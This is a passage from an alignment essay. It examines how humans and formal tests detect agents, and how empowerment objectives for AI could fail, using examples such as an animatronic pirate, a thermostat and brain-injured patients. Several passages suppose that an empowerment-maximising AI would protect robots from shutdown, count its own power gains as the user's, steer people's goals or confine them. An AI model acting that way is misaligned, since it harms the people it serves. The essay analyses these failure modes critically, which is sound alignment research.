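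### Chatbots, and AI models as observers

A chatbot has no eyes and doesn't move, but it replies to everything. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, did this by looking for keywords and turning people's statements into questions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges chatted by text with a person and a program at the same time, then had to say which was the person. The judges picked ELIZA over the human in 23% of conversations, and GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to play a particular character, in 73%.

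The test measures whether judges can tell humans from machines, so it measures agency detection only indirectly. ELIZA's result is still informative because ELIZA is close to a text version of an animatronic pirate. Its score suggests that a short list of rules can sometimes pass as human even when judges are actively looking for the machine.

Many people who know they are talking to a machine still attribute a mind to it. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 people in the United States about ChatGPT, and 67% thought it had at least some chance of having experiences. People who used ChatGPT more rated the chance higher. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, notes that people describe language models as wanting or deciding things even when they know the models have no inner life. According to Macrine, the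 standard account dismisses this as naive anthropomorphism, the misfiring of an agency detector that evolved in very different surroundings.

A system might act toward ends without any inner life, so "misfiring" may be the wrong word for some of these cases. Some programs built on language models now work on a task for hours and try another method when the first one fails. The pirate does neither. Someone who says such a program is trying to fix a bug could be right about its agency, even if they would be wrong to feel sorry for it. ELIZA and these programs produce a similar impression, so the impression is of little use for telling them apart.

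Researchers have also tested AI models as observers. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić and colleagues, 2023) compared how eleven-month-olds and neural networks responded to the same simple animations, after the networks had been trained on similar ones. The infants expected a moving shape to head for the same object, even in a new place, and to take an efficient route. The networks failed to capture these expectations. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2025) tested models that handle both text and images, using still pictures. Some of the pictures required viewers to infer what a character wanted from the path it took, and the models fell short of human performance.

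Both results are for systems that were replaced long ago, so we can't use them to judge how well a current model would do. A fair test would also be difficult to design. Psychology textbooks have described Heider and Simmel's film for eighty years, and a model trained on them can report that the large triangle is a bully without inferring it from the movement. New animations would avoid this, but they would also have to include scripted shapes that only look purposeful. Otherwise, a model could score well by finding agents in every film, and it would mistake the pirate for an agent too.

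### An AI that inherits the cues

An AI might rely on the same cues as humans because its makers build them in. Byrnes thinks that a brain-like AI driven only by curiosity could spend its time studying the colours of pebbles, so it would need an additional drive to pay attention to people. He thinks that this drive in humans relies on superficial cues, such as the sound of speech, which a dedicated circuit responds to. Cannell replies that children hear so much speech that any good learner would form a model of it, and that an inborn detector can only speed this up. But his own method for connecting an AI's objective to its learned concepts, correlation-guided proxy matching, also starts from a crude detector.

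Lifelike machines could mislead that method. For example, an AI might meet 100 people, 100 animatronic figures and 300 ordinary objects while it is growing up, and its crude detector might respond to 80 of the people, 75 of the figures and 60 of the objects. The AI might also learn one concept for people and a broader one for everything with a moving face. The detector would have responded to 80% of the people and about 34% of everything else. It would have responded to about 78% of the things with moving faces and 20% of the things without them. The broader concept separates the detector's signals better, so the matching process would probably choose it, and the AI would set out to empower animatronic figures along with people.

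The AI's makers could keep animatronic figures out of its early life, as Cannell's simulated worlds with primitive technology would do anyway. The detector would then pick out people quite well. But the AI would first encounter an animatronic figure after its release, and nobody would have seen beforehand how it applies its concept of a person to one.

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes writes that he expects a very capable AI to end up with true beliefs. If so, it would understand the animatronic pirate better than any visitor does. But that understanding would stop the AI from helping the pirate only if its objective depended on it. An AI whose reward still came from the crude cue could know exactly how the pirate works and still help it, just as people who understand sweeteners still enjoy diet drinks.

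Helping the robots could come at people's expense. Suppose an AI divides 100 hours a week equally among the agents in a care home with 20 residents, so each resident gets five hours. If the home buys 30 robotic cats that purr and turn their heads, and the AI takes them for agents, each resident gets two. The AI might also protect the cats from the residents, because switching off a machine takes away everything it could have done. Likewise, an AI that counted the robot in Horstmann and colleagues' experiment as an agent would have a reason to stop the participants from switching it off.

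People also build machines to look like agents. Toy makers and chatbot companies already have commercial reasons to add big eyes or a pleading voice, and an AI that gave resources to whatever showed these features would create another reason to do so. Anyone who wanted more of the AI's help could set out a thousand cheap figures with these features. A friend can usually correct a person who mistakes a figure for an agent, but every copy of the same AI would make the same mistake.

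Making the AI harder to convince is only a partial answer, because some people give off very few cues of agency. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien and colleagues (2024) asked 241 patients with brain injuries, who showed no visible response to commands, to imagine doing things such as playing tennis, and recorded their brain activity. The recordings showed that 60 of them, about one in four, were following the instructions. These patients don't move toward anything or answer anyone, so the pirate gives off more cues than they do. Any threshold strict enough to exclude the pirate would exclude them too.

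An AI wouldn't have to detect agents by the cues humans use. One commenter who debated the proposal with Cannell pointed out that our ability to read minds suits our ancestors' needs, and that an AI which developed in other surroundings might draw the line around agents somewhere else. It might treat a human body as a collection of atoms that "want" to obey the laws of physics. After the discussion, the commenter decided that different minds were more likely than he had thought to share the same idea of empowering an agent, and he no longer considered this the main worry. He may be right, but such an AI would still detect agents where there are none, as people do with mechanical pirates, and we might not recognise its errors as easily as our own.

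An intervention usually settles the hard cases. Bodien and colleagues gave their patients instructions and looked for a change. Similarly, one can take away the pirate's mug and see whether its arm does anything different. The same check would work on most people, who would look for the mug or ask for it back. But if an AI kept taking things from people to find out whether they wanted them, it would reduce their options while deciding whether to increase them.

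## Can a formal test pick out agents?

Taking away the pirate's mug is a small experiment, and several researchers have tried to express experiments like it mathematically. A formal test could ignore the cues that fool people, such as eyes and lively movement. It should reject the pirate, accept a person, and give some answer for a thermostat, which does keep a room at 20 degrees but is barely more complicated than a light switch.

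### Treating a thing as if it had goals

Most of these tests start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. We take this stance when we predict what something will do by assuming it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Dennett contrasts it with the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics, and the design stance, which relies on how something's makers meant it to work. He thinks we are justified in calling something an agent when the intentional stance helps us predict what it will do.

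The stance doesn't help with a thrown stone, because assuming that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a curve, and Newton's laws give the curve directly. It helps a great deal with a woman who wants to catch the 8.15 train, because nobody could work out from physics that she will be on the platform at 8.10. With the pirate, it depends on what the observer knows. A visitor can predict the next few seconds fairly well by assuming that the pirate wants a drink, but a technician with the script can predict them perfectly without that assumption.

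### Weighing two explanations

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a probability. They compare two kinds of explanation. A device explanation is a rule that gives an output for each input, such as "turn when there is a wall ahead". An agent explanation is a goal, plus the assumption that the thing mostly does what serves the goal. For an observer who starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

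P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Each probability on the right is a weighted average over many possible goals or rules. If the observed behaviour has a probability of 1 in 100 under the goals and 1 in 1,000 under the rules, the probability that the thing is an agent is 0.91.

The researchers tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent explanation, the triangle was trying to reach one of the balloons. Under the device explanation, it followed some rule that set each move based on the previous move and the contents of the cell ahead. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was over 200 million times more probable. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times more probable. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach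 a balloon 36 steps away was still classified as an agent, so an agent doesn't have to be competent. A triangle that moved at random had a 0.92 probability of being a device, although neither explanation predicted its moves well.

Dennett calls the thermostat the simplest artefact that can support the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case, because the rule "if it's too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally short. A program that plays the board game Go well is easier to classify as an agent, even if it only reacts to each position without looking ahead. Its goal, to win, is much shorter to state than its rule, which is a huge list of numbers.

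The result for the pirate depends on how many shows one watches. Suppose its script has 20 movements, each chosen from four possibilities, so it takes 40 bits to write down. Suppose the goal of having a drink takes almost no bits to state but leaves two equally likely movements at each point, which adds 20 bits of uncertainty per show. If each bit halves an explanation's weight, the agent explanation is about a million times more probable after one show, so a visitor who passes once in a boat has good reason to see an agent. The two explanations are equally probable after two identical shows, and after three the device explanation is about a million times more probable. A technician who works there all day therefore has good reason not to see an agent.

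The weights are hard to set fairly. If a device can be any computer program, one such program calculates what a goal-seeker would do and does it, so the agent explanation can never beat the device explanation by more than the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, but this can make everything look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't apply to the planning in the agent explanation. They propose a further penalty on goals to compensate. These adjustments are reasonable, but each one moves the line between agents and devices.

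### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that such a comparison uses only a thing's actual behaviour. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves just as it would if it wanted to stop the water. They define an agent as something that would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Cannell cites this formal definition.

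Their example is a mouse on an icy row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the ice sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the ice so that it sends the mouse the wrong way three-quarters of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the new ice will start going left.

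The full procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the variables, such as the mouse's move, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable has a mechanism, which is the rule by which it responds to the others.
2. Change one mechanism at a time, hold the rest fixed, and record which other mechanisms change in response.
3. Cut the suspected decision off from its effects. If its mechanism still responds, it wasn't responding for the sake of those effects.
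4. Cut each outcome off from everything it leads to. If the decision still responds to changes in how that outcome comes about, the outcome is an end and not just a means.
5. Group the decisions with the ends they respond to. Each group is an agent.

In symbols, the second step finds that a policy responds to the ice if

P(policy | do(ice = a), rest fixed) ≠ P(policy | do(ice = b), rest fixed),

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the ice and doesn't merely observe it. The third step excludes things like a door that sticks in damp weather. The door's behaviour changes with the weather, but it would stick just as much if nobody ever needed to open it. The fourth step shows that the mouse cares about its position only as a means, because it would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese.

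To apply the test to the pirate, a technician could swap two wires so that the signal that used to raise the arm now lowers it. The pirate would fail the test because it would send the same signals as before and pour its drink on the floor. A man whose arm moved the wrong way would pass because he would soon try something else. The test therefore correctly tells them apart, even though the pirate's eyes and lifelike movement suggest that it is an agent.

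But a visitor in a boat can't swap the wires. As long as nothing changes, a pirate with a good enough script looks just like a man having a drink. The visitor needs either to do the experiment or to know how the pirate works, which would already tell them most of what they need to decide whether it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues assume that experimenters can set each mechanism however they like and that agents respond optimally. They prove that their procedure is correct under these and three further assumptions, and note that it may find agents that aren't there if the assumptions fail. They leave open when observation alone could reveal an agent.

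The answer also depends on whether one counts the pirate's makers as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater is replaced with a cooler. It still turns the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. Similarly, the pirate's designers would have written a different script if they had known about the swapped wires. The same reasoning applies to most AI systems that learn by trial and error, because the training process adapts but the finished system usually doesn't. But a system that notices a failure and tries another method may pass the test by itself, even if its makers have stopped training it.

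Leaving variables out of a model can make something look like an agent when it isn't. If the model omits a decision but includes its direct effects, the procedure labels those effects as decisions. Suppose a technician rewrites the pirate's script after each change to the wires. If an observer's model includes the pirate but not the technician, the pirate will appear to adapt. Omitting variables can also hide a real agent. Some brain-injured patients can follow instructions only in their imagination, so they fail the test if the variables cover only visible movements and pass if the variables include brain activity.

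### Measuring how goal-directed something is

The causal test gives only a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a number. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision D between k options in situation S, with a goal written as a utility function U,

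MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(D | S)] − log(1/k).

Here E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and π_β is the behaviour expected of a system that pursues the goal with skill β. π_β gives each option d in situation s a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of d in s). At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best option approaches 1. Because β is chosen to give the best fit, a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed.

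A mouse sees cheese on its left or right, each half of the time, and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model predicts this with an 80% chance, and its average log-probability is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese gets the maximum score of 0.69, which is one bit. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any system that can't affect the outcome.

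The measure gave sensible results in small experiments on a grid with a cliff and a gusty wind. Scores fell toward zero as the behaviour became more random. They also fell when the target was larger, because hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

The pirate can score either the minimum or the maximum, depending on the goal being tested. Suppose the mug is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the pirate always reaches left. If the goal is to get the mug, the pirate reaches towards it only half of the time and scores 0, while a thirsty man who always reaches for the mug scores 0.69. If the goal is to have a hand on the left, the pirate also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system with fixed behaviour can get the maximum score when the goal is defined in terms of its own actions. For the same reason, they think measuring a language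 model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would tell us little.

The thermostat scores 0.69 for keeping the room near 20 degrees, if the room is too cold as often as it is too warm. With the cooler installed, it would reliably make things worse and still score 0.69, because under this measure always missing a goal is as systematic as always reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a negative score. They also warn that the measure may take too much computation in complicated settings, and that one can't calculate it from observations alone, but has to be able to try out other behaviour in the same surroundings.

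Developers and regulators can test a system for agency more easily than an AI can test a stranger. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring and limiting the agency of systems built on language models, which it treats as separate from their intelligence. The owner of such a system can run it a thousand times in a simulated office, but an AI trying to tell whether the figure on a bench is a person has no copy of that figure to experiment on.

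### When the ends are easier to predict than the means

A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. Abram Demski's *Vingean Agency* describes a kind of agency that combines unpredictable actions with a predictable outcome in this way. It is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict anyone smarter than oneself. In Demski's example, Bob thinks Alice knows everything he does and possibly more. He can't work out what she will do, so he can only ask what would serve her goals.

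This kind of agency "vanishes if you examine it too closely". If Bob learns enough to predict each of Alice's moves, he no longer needs to think about her goals. Ants have little agency relative to Demski because he knows how they find the food in his house. The pirate has some relative to a visitor but none relative to the technician.

If an AI used this test to find agents, the test would work worst when it mattered most. A weak AI would see agents everywhere, and a very capable one might predict people so well that they no longer counted as agents. One commenter replied that a concept can remain useful even when better predictions are possible. We can explain why a helium balloon rises by comparing its density with the air's, even if a powerful computer could calculate the path of every molecule. Demski also suggests that agency might be relative to some less informed point of view, which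 a better-informed observer can still adopt, as he does when he thinks of ants as things that simply find food. People would then still count as agents. But somebody would have to decide how little the imagined observer knows, and an observer who knew little enough would count the pirate as an agent again.

### Can empowerment find the agents?

Cannell hoped that one measure, the capacity of the channel from actions to the future, could both find agents and score them. But a random-number generator wired to a city's traffic lights can have a high-capacity channel without having a goal, and it can even score higher than a person.

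A random-number generator could control a dam with 16 gates, opening or shutting each one every hour. If every pattern floods a different set of fields, there are 65,536 possible outcomes, and the generator has a capacity of 16 bits. A farmer downstream who can reach any of eight places within the hour has 3 bits. By this measure, the generator is much more of an agent than the farmer. Cannell has granted that an output can have empowerment even if no agent controls it, so this counterexample is hard to avoid.

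Replacing the capacity with the information that actually passes through the channel doesn't help. The generator uses all its patterns equally often, so it still scores 16 bits. A farmer who goes home every evening scores zero, as does a switch that nobody moves. Pursuing a goal often makes behaviour less varied, which lowers the score. MacDermott and colleagues' measure ranks the farmer above the random generator, which scores zero.

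A test that also required plasticity, Abel's second property of agents, would exclude the generator, but not a controller that reads the river level and looks up a gate pattern in a table filled in by coin tosses. That controller responds to what it observes and has large effects, but it has no goal.

The important word in Cannell's suggestion may be "maintains". An agent might be something that acts to keep its channel open, as a person does by repairing a broken wheelchair. The generator wouldn't repair a cut cable. To check this, we would have to know how the system would respond to damage. The causal test examines this kind of response, but capacity doesn't measure it. This reading would also make it doubtful that a monk who gives away everything he owns is an agent.

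Requiring a minimum level of empowerment is also an unsafe way to draw up a first list of candidate agents. Like a strict threshold for visible cues, it would exclude some of the people who most need help, such as prisoners and paralysed patients. Something else must therefore identify the agents before empowerment can serve as an objective.

### Three objects compared

| Test | Scripted pirate | Thermostat | Person |
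|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | Helps a visitor, not a technician | Helps slightly | Helps a great deal |
| Orseau and colleagues' comparison | Agent after one show, device after several | About even | Agent |
| Kenton and colleagues' causal test | Fails alone, passes with its designers | Fails alone, passes with its designers | Passes if aware of the change |
| MacDermott and colleagues' measure | 0 for reaching a mug that moves, 0.69 for its own hand position | 0.69 for room temperature | 0.69 for reaching the mug, more over many decisions |
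| Vingean agency | Some for a visitor, none for a technician | Little for anyone who knows how it works | High, unless the observer can predict each move |
| Channel capacity | 0 bits if only the script counts, more if the motors could move freely | At most 1 bit per on–off choice | Usually many bits |

The person does well on every test in ordinary conditions. The pirate can pass each test if the observer knows too little or chooses unsuitable variables. The causal test comes closest to what the proposal about AI needs, because it gives a clear reason not to count the pirate as an agent. It also rules out the thermostat, a result most people would probably accept.

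### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that such choices are unavoidable. It starts from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. Each condition requires the observer to make a decision: where to draw the boundary, which causal variables to use, which goals are meaningful, and which changes count as adapting. Together, these decisions make up what the paper calls a reference frame.

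They argue that without a rule for excluding trivial goals, anything has a goal. A broken thermostat that always gives the same output could have the goal of giving that output, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A goal of total indifference fits any behaviour. Adaptation is just as hard to establish. A thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, but it always follows the same rule, so one can call it adaptive or fixed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It criticises both MacDermott and colleagues' definition and the approach of looking for goals inside a system.

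This conclusion is stronger than the argument about frames supports. Speed is also relative to a frame, but the police can still measure it because everyone agrees to measure it relative to the road. Abel and colleagues don't claim that all frames are equally good, and they suggest that one might choose between them by how well they predict or explain. They also say that their argument is purely philosophical and that a formal proof is still to come. Even the weaker claim, that agency is relative to a frame, matters for an AI's objective, because the designers have to either choose a frame and build it in or leave the choice to an AI whose score depends on it.

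Some researchers hope to use a better theory to make the choice. One candidate is active inference, which treats the brain as a prediction machine and action as a way to make some of its predictions come true. For example, a person has something like a fixed prediction that their body temperature will be normal, and puts on a coat when the cold might make that prediction wrong. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, told Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that supporters have extended the theory to all living things, but that it is unfinished and its claims may go too far. A thermostat also seems to fit the description, since it has a set temperature and acts to make the room match it.

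*We are confused about agency*, an online essay, compares agency with life, which has common principles but many different mechanisms, and argues that a very clean theory of agents with limited computing power is unlikely. One commenter replied that flaws in a theory usually mean a better one can be found, and another that biologists before Darwin could have been just as satisfied with what they knew. Either side may be right. But while biologists can leave it undecided whether a virus is alive, an AI that hands out help has to choose how to treat each doubtful case, even if it chooses to do nothing.

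### Where an agent ends

Abel and colleagues repeat the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which one can treat as part of the person or part of their surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. A blind woman's cane works almost like part of her hand, but it is an ordinary object once she puts it in the cupboard. It is also unclear where to draw the boundary inside an AI, where one could count a whole neural network as the agent or only its last few layers. Some standard quantities, including which policy is best, change with the boundary.

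For an AI that is supposed to empower a user, the most dangerous boundary to draw around that user is one that includes the AI. Suppose a person has 3 bits of empowerment and a robot has 10, and their options don't affect each other. Counted as one agent, they have 13 bits. If the robot gains 2 bits and the person loses 1 as a result, the total rises to 14. An AI that used this boundary could therefore count its own gains in power as empowering the user, even when the user was worse off.

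Kenton and colleagues' procedure can make this mistake. They describe a game in which a robot tries to help a human whose preferences it can't observe directly, and both receive the same utility. Because the procedure groups decisions by the ends they serve, it treats the human and the robot as a single agent. The researchers acknowledge that this is wrong and hope to correct it. Until they do, the procedure would be especially likely to miss the distinction between a person and an AI that fully shared that person's goals.

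### Whether groups count

Kenton and colleagues give a firm that sets its prices to make a profit as an example of an agent. The firm passes their test because it would set different prices if its customers reacted differently. Its employees would also pass, since they would change their behaviour if the firm paid them for something else.

Kenton and colleagues show how a model's level of detail affects the number of agents in it. Some AI systems consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model of such a system has two agents, because the actor tries to follow the critic's advice and the critic tries to predict correctly. A coarser model has a single agent that seeks reward. They consider both descriptions accurate. But a model that treats only the critic as an agent would lead to the false conclusion that the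 system isn't trying to influence the world.

The test can show that a firm and its employees all qualify as agents, but it can't show whom an AI should empower. If the AI gave every agent an equal share of its help, a man who founded five companies might get six shares. The designers could limit the AI's help to individual people, and most people would probably prefer that. But the designers would then be relying on a judgement about who matters, which no test for agency provides.

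### The same agent later

People change their goals, so a test for agents has to allow for that. Orseau and colleagues had their triangle head for one balloon, then turn away and go to another. The agent explanation did much worse than the device explanation when it assumed a single fixed goal, but it did much better when the goal could occasionally change, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Something can therefore change goals and still count as an agent, provided it doesn't do so too often.

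This shows that the triangle was an agent throughout, but not that it was the same agent. The researchers could assume it was the same because they were watching one triangle on a screen. Kenton and colleagues' procedure links decisions made at different times by the utility they serve. Applied strictly to people, it would count a woman who trained as a dancer and later wanted only a quiet farm as two agents, and it could count two parents who wanted exactly the same thing for their child as one.

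The choice of criterion would affect how an AI treats people. If the dancer stops existing when her goals change, an AI designed to empower her has a reason to keep her from changing them. If she instead remains the same agent as long as each day's changes are small, the AI could lead her step by step toward becoming someone with far more options and none of her present concerns. The AI would record a large gain in her empowerment, and the formula would not count the loss of her earlier concerns.

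## Can another agent's empowerment be defined and measured?

Even if an AI has correctly identified a person and can keep track of her as she changes, to empower her it still needs a formula that specifies her possible actions, the outcomes that count, the probability that each action leads to each outcome, and a time horizon. Klyubin and colleagues knew all of these because they had designed the grid they studied. For a real person, the AI or its makers have to choose them, and several natural choices give absurd results.

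### What she senses, or what happens

Klyubin and colleagues meant empowerment to cover only influence that the agent can perceive, so they measured the channel from its actions to its own sensor. Salge and colleagues describe this measure as combining how well one can steer a system with how well one can observe it, two ideas from control engineering.

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* points out that an agent can score highly on this measure by feeding its actions straight back to its senses. For example, a woman in a text-only game can walk to any of ten rooms, which gives her 3.3 bits. The game also has an echo command that prints whatever she types. With eight letters, she can produce about 209 billion different lines, which gives her 37.6 bits. An AI using the sensor-based measure would lead her to the echo command and keep her there, although her typing changes nothing else in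 the game. A mirror does the same for gestures, and Cannell notes that people find mirrors unusually fascinating, especially in virtual reality.

Cannell expects that using world states instead of sensor readings will avoid most of this problem, because what a person senses at one moment is only a small part of the state. But the echoed line is also part of the world while it is on the screen, so if the AI's description of the world includes every letter on every screen, the echo command counts for 37.6 bits again.

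A complete description of the world makes empowerment a less useful measure. Salge and colleagues consider an agent that can sense every action it has ever taken. Each sequence of actions then leads to a different state, so the agent's empowerment is the same everywhere. Describing the world down to the last air molecule would have a similar effect. If a prisoner and a free man can each wave their arms in the same thousand ways, each movement stirs the air differently, so both have an empowerment of 9.97 bits.

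Measuring empowerment over world states also no longer requires that she can perceive her influence. If her shopping unexpectedly changes the stock in a thousand warehouses, the measure counts those changes as her power, even though she will never hear of them.

### Twenty light switches and an operation

Someone therefore has to decide which differences between states count. Suppose a woman's house has twenty lamps, each with its own switch. She can produce 1,048,576 patterns of light, which gives her 20 bits of empowerment. Her choice of whether to have an operation has two outcomes, which gives her 1 bit. If an AI compared only the number of bits and could preserve just one of these, it would preserve her control of the lamps.

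One could describe the house more coarsely. If only the number of lit lamps counts, there are 21 outcomes and the switches are worth 4.39 bits. If it only matters whether the house is completely dark, they are worth 1 bit, the same as the operation. Nothing in the formula determines which description to use. Salge and colleagues treat this freedom as useful, because a designer who wants an agent to concentrate on changing its location can compute its empowerment from a location sensor alone. This is convenient for a robot in a maze, but a designer who chooses the description for a person is deciding what matters in her life.

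Cannell could answer that measuring empowerment over a longer horizon would capture the operation's importance, which lies in what the patient can do afterwards. Suppose she could reach 1,000 different states within a year if she had the operation and 10 other states if she didn't. With a free choice she can reach 1,010 states, which is 9.98 bits of empowerment. If the AI forced her to have the operation, she could reach 1,000 states, or 9.97 bits. If it prevented the operation, she could reach only 10, or 3.32 bits. The longer horizon therefore makes the operation valuable, but her right to refuse it adds only about 0.014 bits, while one more independent light switch would add one bit.

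The AI could give more weight to the outcomes she cares about, but then it would need the model of her values that the proposal was meant to avoid. Its designers could instead fix one set of weights for everybody, which would keep the objective short, but they would have to know what people in general care about.

### Buttons with a secret key

A drinks machine has four buttons, labelled tea, coffee, soup and water. Anyone who can read the labels has 2 bits of empowerment over what comes out. If somebody scrambles the wiring according to a secret key, each button still produces one definite drink, so there are four reachable outcomes and the formula still gives 2 bits. But someone who wants soup and doesn't have the key now has only a one in four chance of getting it.

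A commenter on Cannell's essay made the same objection using a much bigger machine. An AI that maximised a person's empowerment might force them to sit in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. The person would be "in control" by the formula's standards but unlikely to create a universe they liked. The commenter pointed out that most one-to-one matchings of actions to outcomes have this problem. Four buttons can be wired to four drinks in 24 ways, only one of which agrees with the labels, and twenty buttons can be wired to twenty drinks in about 2.4 billion billion ways. The box would also score higher than a helpful AI, because people often want limits on their own power, such as being unable to destroy the sun with a typing error.

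The survey by Salge and colleagues contains the beginnings of an answer. They distinguish the empowerment of an agent that knows the exact state of the world from that of an agent that knows only part of it. Write r for the true state, including the wiring, and k for what the woman knows. Her empowerment given her knowledge is

E(k) = max I(A; S | k), where p(s | a, k) = Σᵣ p(r | k) p(s | a, r).

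The sum averages over all the states consistent with what she knows. If she has no idea how the buttons work, each button gives each drink with probability one in four, and she has 0 bits. If she knows only which button gives tea, she has 1 bit, because she can choose between tea and something else. If she knows the whole key, she has 2 bits. If she starts with no idea, an AI with this objective would gain 2 bits by telling her the key, as a helpful AI should.

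This version of the formula handles the box, but the AI has to know what she knows. The manual may be in her kitchen drawer, but she may not have read it or may have misunderstood it. The AI also has to consider what she could find out. After trying three buttons, she could work out the fourth by elimination. The usual open-loop formula misses this because it assumes she chooses all her presses in advance. A closed-loop version, in which later actions can depend on what she has seen, gives her 2 bits of empowerment over the fourth drink. Salge and colleagues guessed that the two versions would differ little in most settings, but they can differ completely for anyone who is still learning. Learning wouldn't help the person at the commenter's box, though, if the first press settled the fate of the universe.

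### A key that nobody could work out

A harder problem is that the original formula doesn't take into account whether a person knows which actions would work. Suppose a woman has written the 64-character secret key to her cryptocurrency savings on a slip of paper, and the only outcomes that count are getting the money and not getting it. She has 1 bit of empowerment. If she loses the slip, the formula still gives her 1 bit, because some string of 64 characters would still open the account. An AI that used this formula would have no reason to help her look for the slip.

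Taking her knowledge into account may not solve this if the formula assumes she can draw every conclusion from what she knows. She no longer knows the secret key, but such accounts typically also have a public key, which anyone may see and which mathematically determines the secret one. If she has the public key, she has all the information she needs and lacks only the computing power, so the formula would still give her 1 bit.

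Cannell suggests counting only the states that an agent could realistically reach, and modelling its future actions as the output of a limited physical computation. To measure another person's empowerment this way, an AI needs a model of how well she plans. If it underestimates her, it may take away options that she was about to learn to use, and its measure of her empowerment would not fall.

The model also has to include her mistakes. A perfect planner loses nothing by receiving a fraudulent email, because she can delete it. The email may increase her empowerment slightly, since it adds the option of sending her savings to a stranger. The AI can recognise the harm only if it expects that she might be fooled. Describing how people make mistakes is one of the harder parts of learning what they want.

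### A wheelchair with a loose cable

The formula treats an agent as something outside the world that can always send any message into it. Cannell acknowledges that real agents are part of the world, so somebody can unplug them.

Suppose a man steers his wheelchair with a joystick that has five commands, one for each of four directions and one for stop. His empowerment over one step is 2.32 bits. Now suppose the joystick's cable comes loose. If the AI defines his actions as the signals that arrive at the motor, it will still calculate 2.32 bits, because different signals would move the chair differently if they arrived. If it defines his actions as movements of his hand, it will calculate zero, because every movement has the same result, and reconnecting the cable will raise his empowerment.

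But his hand could fail too, and then the AI would have to look for his actions somewhere else. One of Bodien and colleagues' patients, who could follow instructions only by imagining the activity, has no empowerment if the AI measures only visible movements. If a scanner could reliably recognise two imagined activities and a computer acted on them, the patient would have 1 bit of empowerment. Cannell therefore wants an AI to learn physical influence as a flexible concept that isn't tied to one fixed output.

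An agent's empowerment falls to zero when it dies because, as Klyubin and colleagues suggested, all its actions have the same effect once a predator has eaten it. The same reasoning applies to the loose cable, provided the AI's world model includes it.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that being part of the world could also make an AI care about others. The world can damage their agent's sensors, motors and way of choosing actions. To survive for long, the agent has to protect its future options, which often depend on other agents. The researchers add that such an agent has no fixed boundary between itself and its surroundings, so it can come to count a reliable partner as part of itself.

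This gives an AI a reason to look after partners it needs, but much less reason to look after someone who is unreliable or no longer useful. It also makes it easy to mistakenly count an AI and its user as one agent.

### How far ahead to look

Empowerment measured over too short a horizon can fail to show that someone is locked in. In one step, an agent in the middle of a closed room of three by three cells can reach five cells, and so can an agent on an open grid, so they have equal empowerment. In two steps, the confined agent can reach 9 cells and the free agent 13. In ten steps, the confined agent can still reach only 9 (3.17 bits), while the free agent can reach 221 (7.79 bits).

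Too long a horizon hides differences as well. In Klyubin and colleagues' maze of 100 cells, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits and ten-step empowerment from 4.50 to 6.41. Salge and colleagues note that with a horizon of 100 steps, the agent could reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment would be log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that can do anything from anywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another.

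The same problem could arise for humans as well as gods. A man who spends thirty days in jail may still be able to reach nearly all the situations in ten years' time that he could have reached otherwise. Because the formula includes only the state at the end of the horizon, an AI that planned ten years ahead might see almost nothing wrong with locking him up for a month. This matters for Cannell's proposal because he relies on long horizons to make different people's goals converge.

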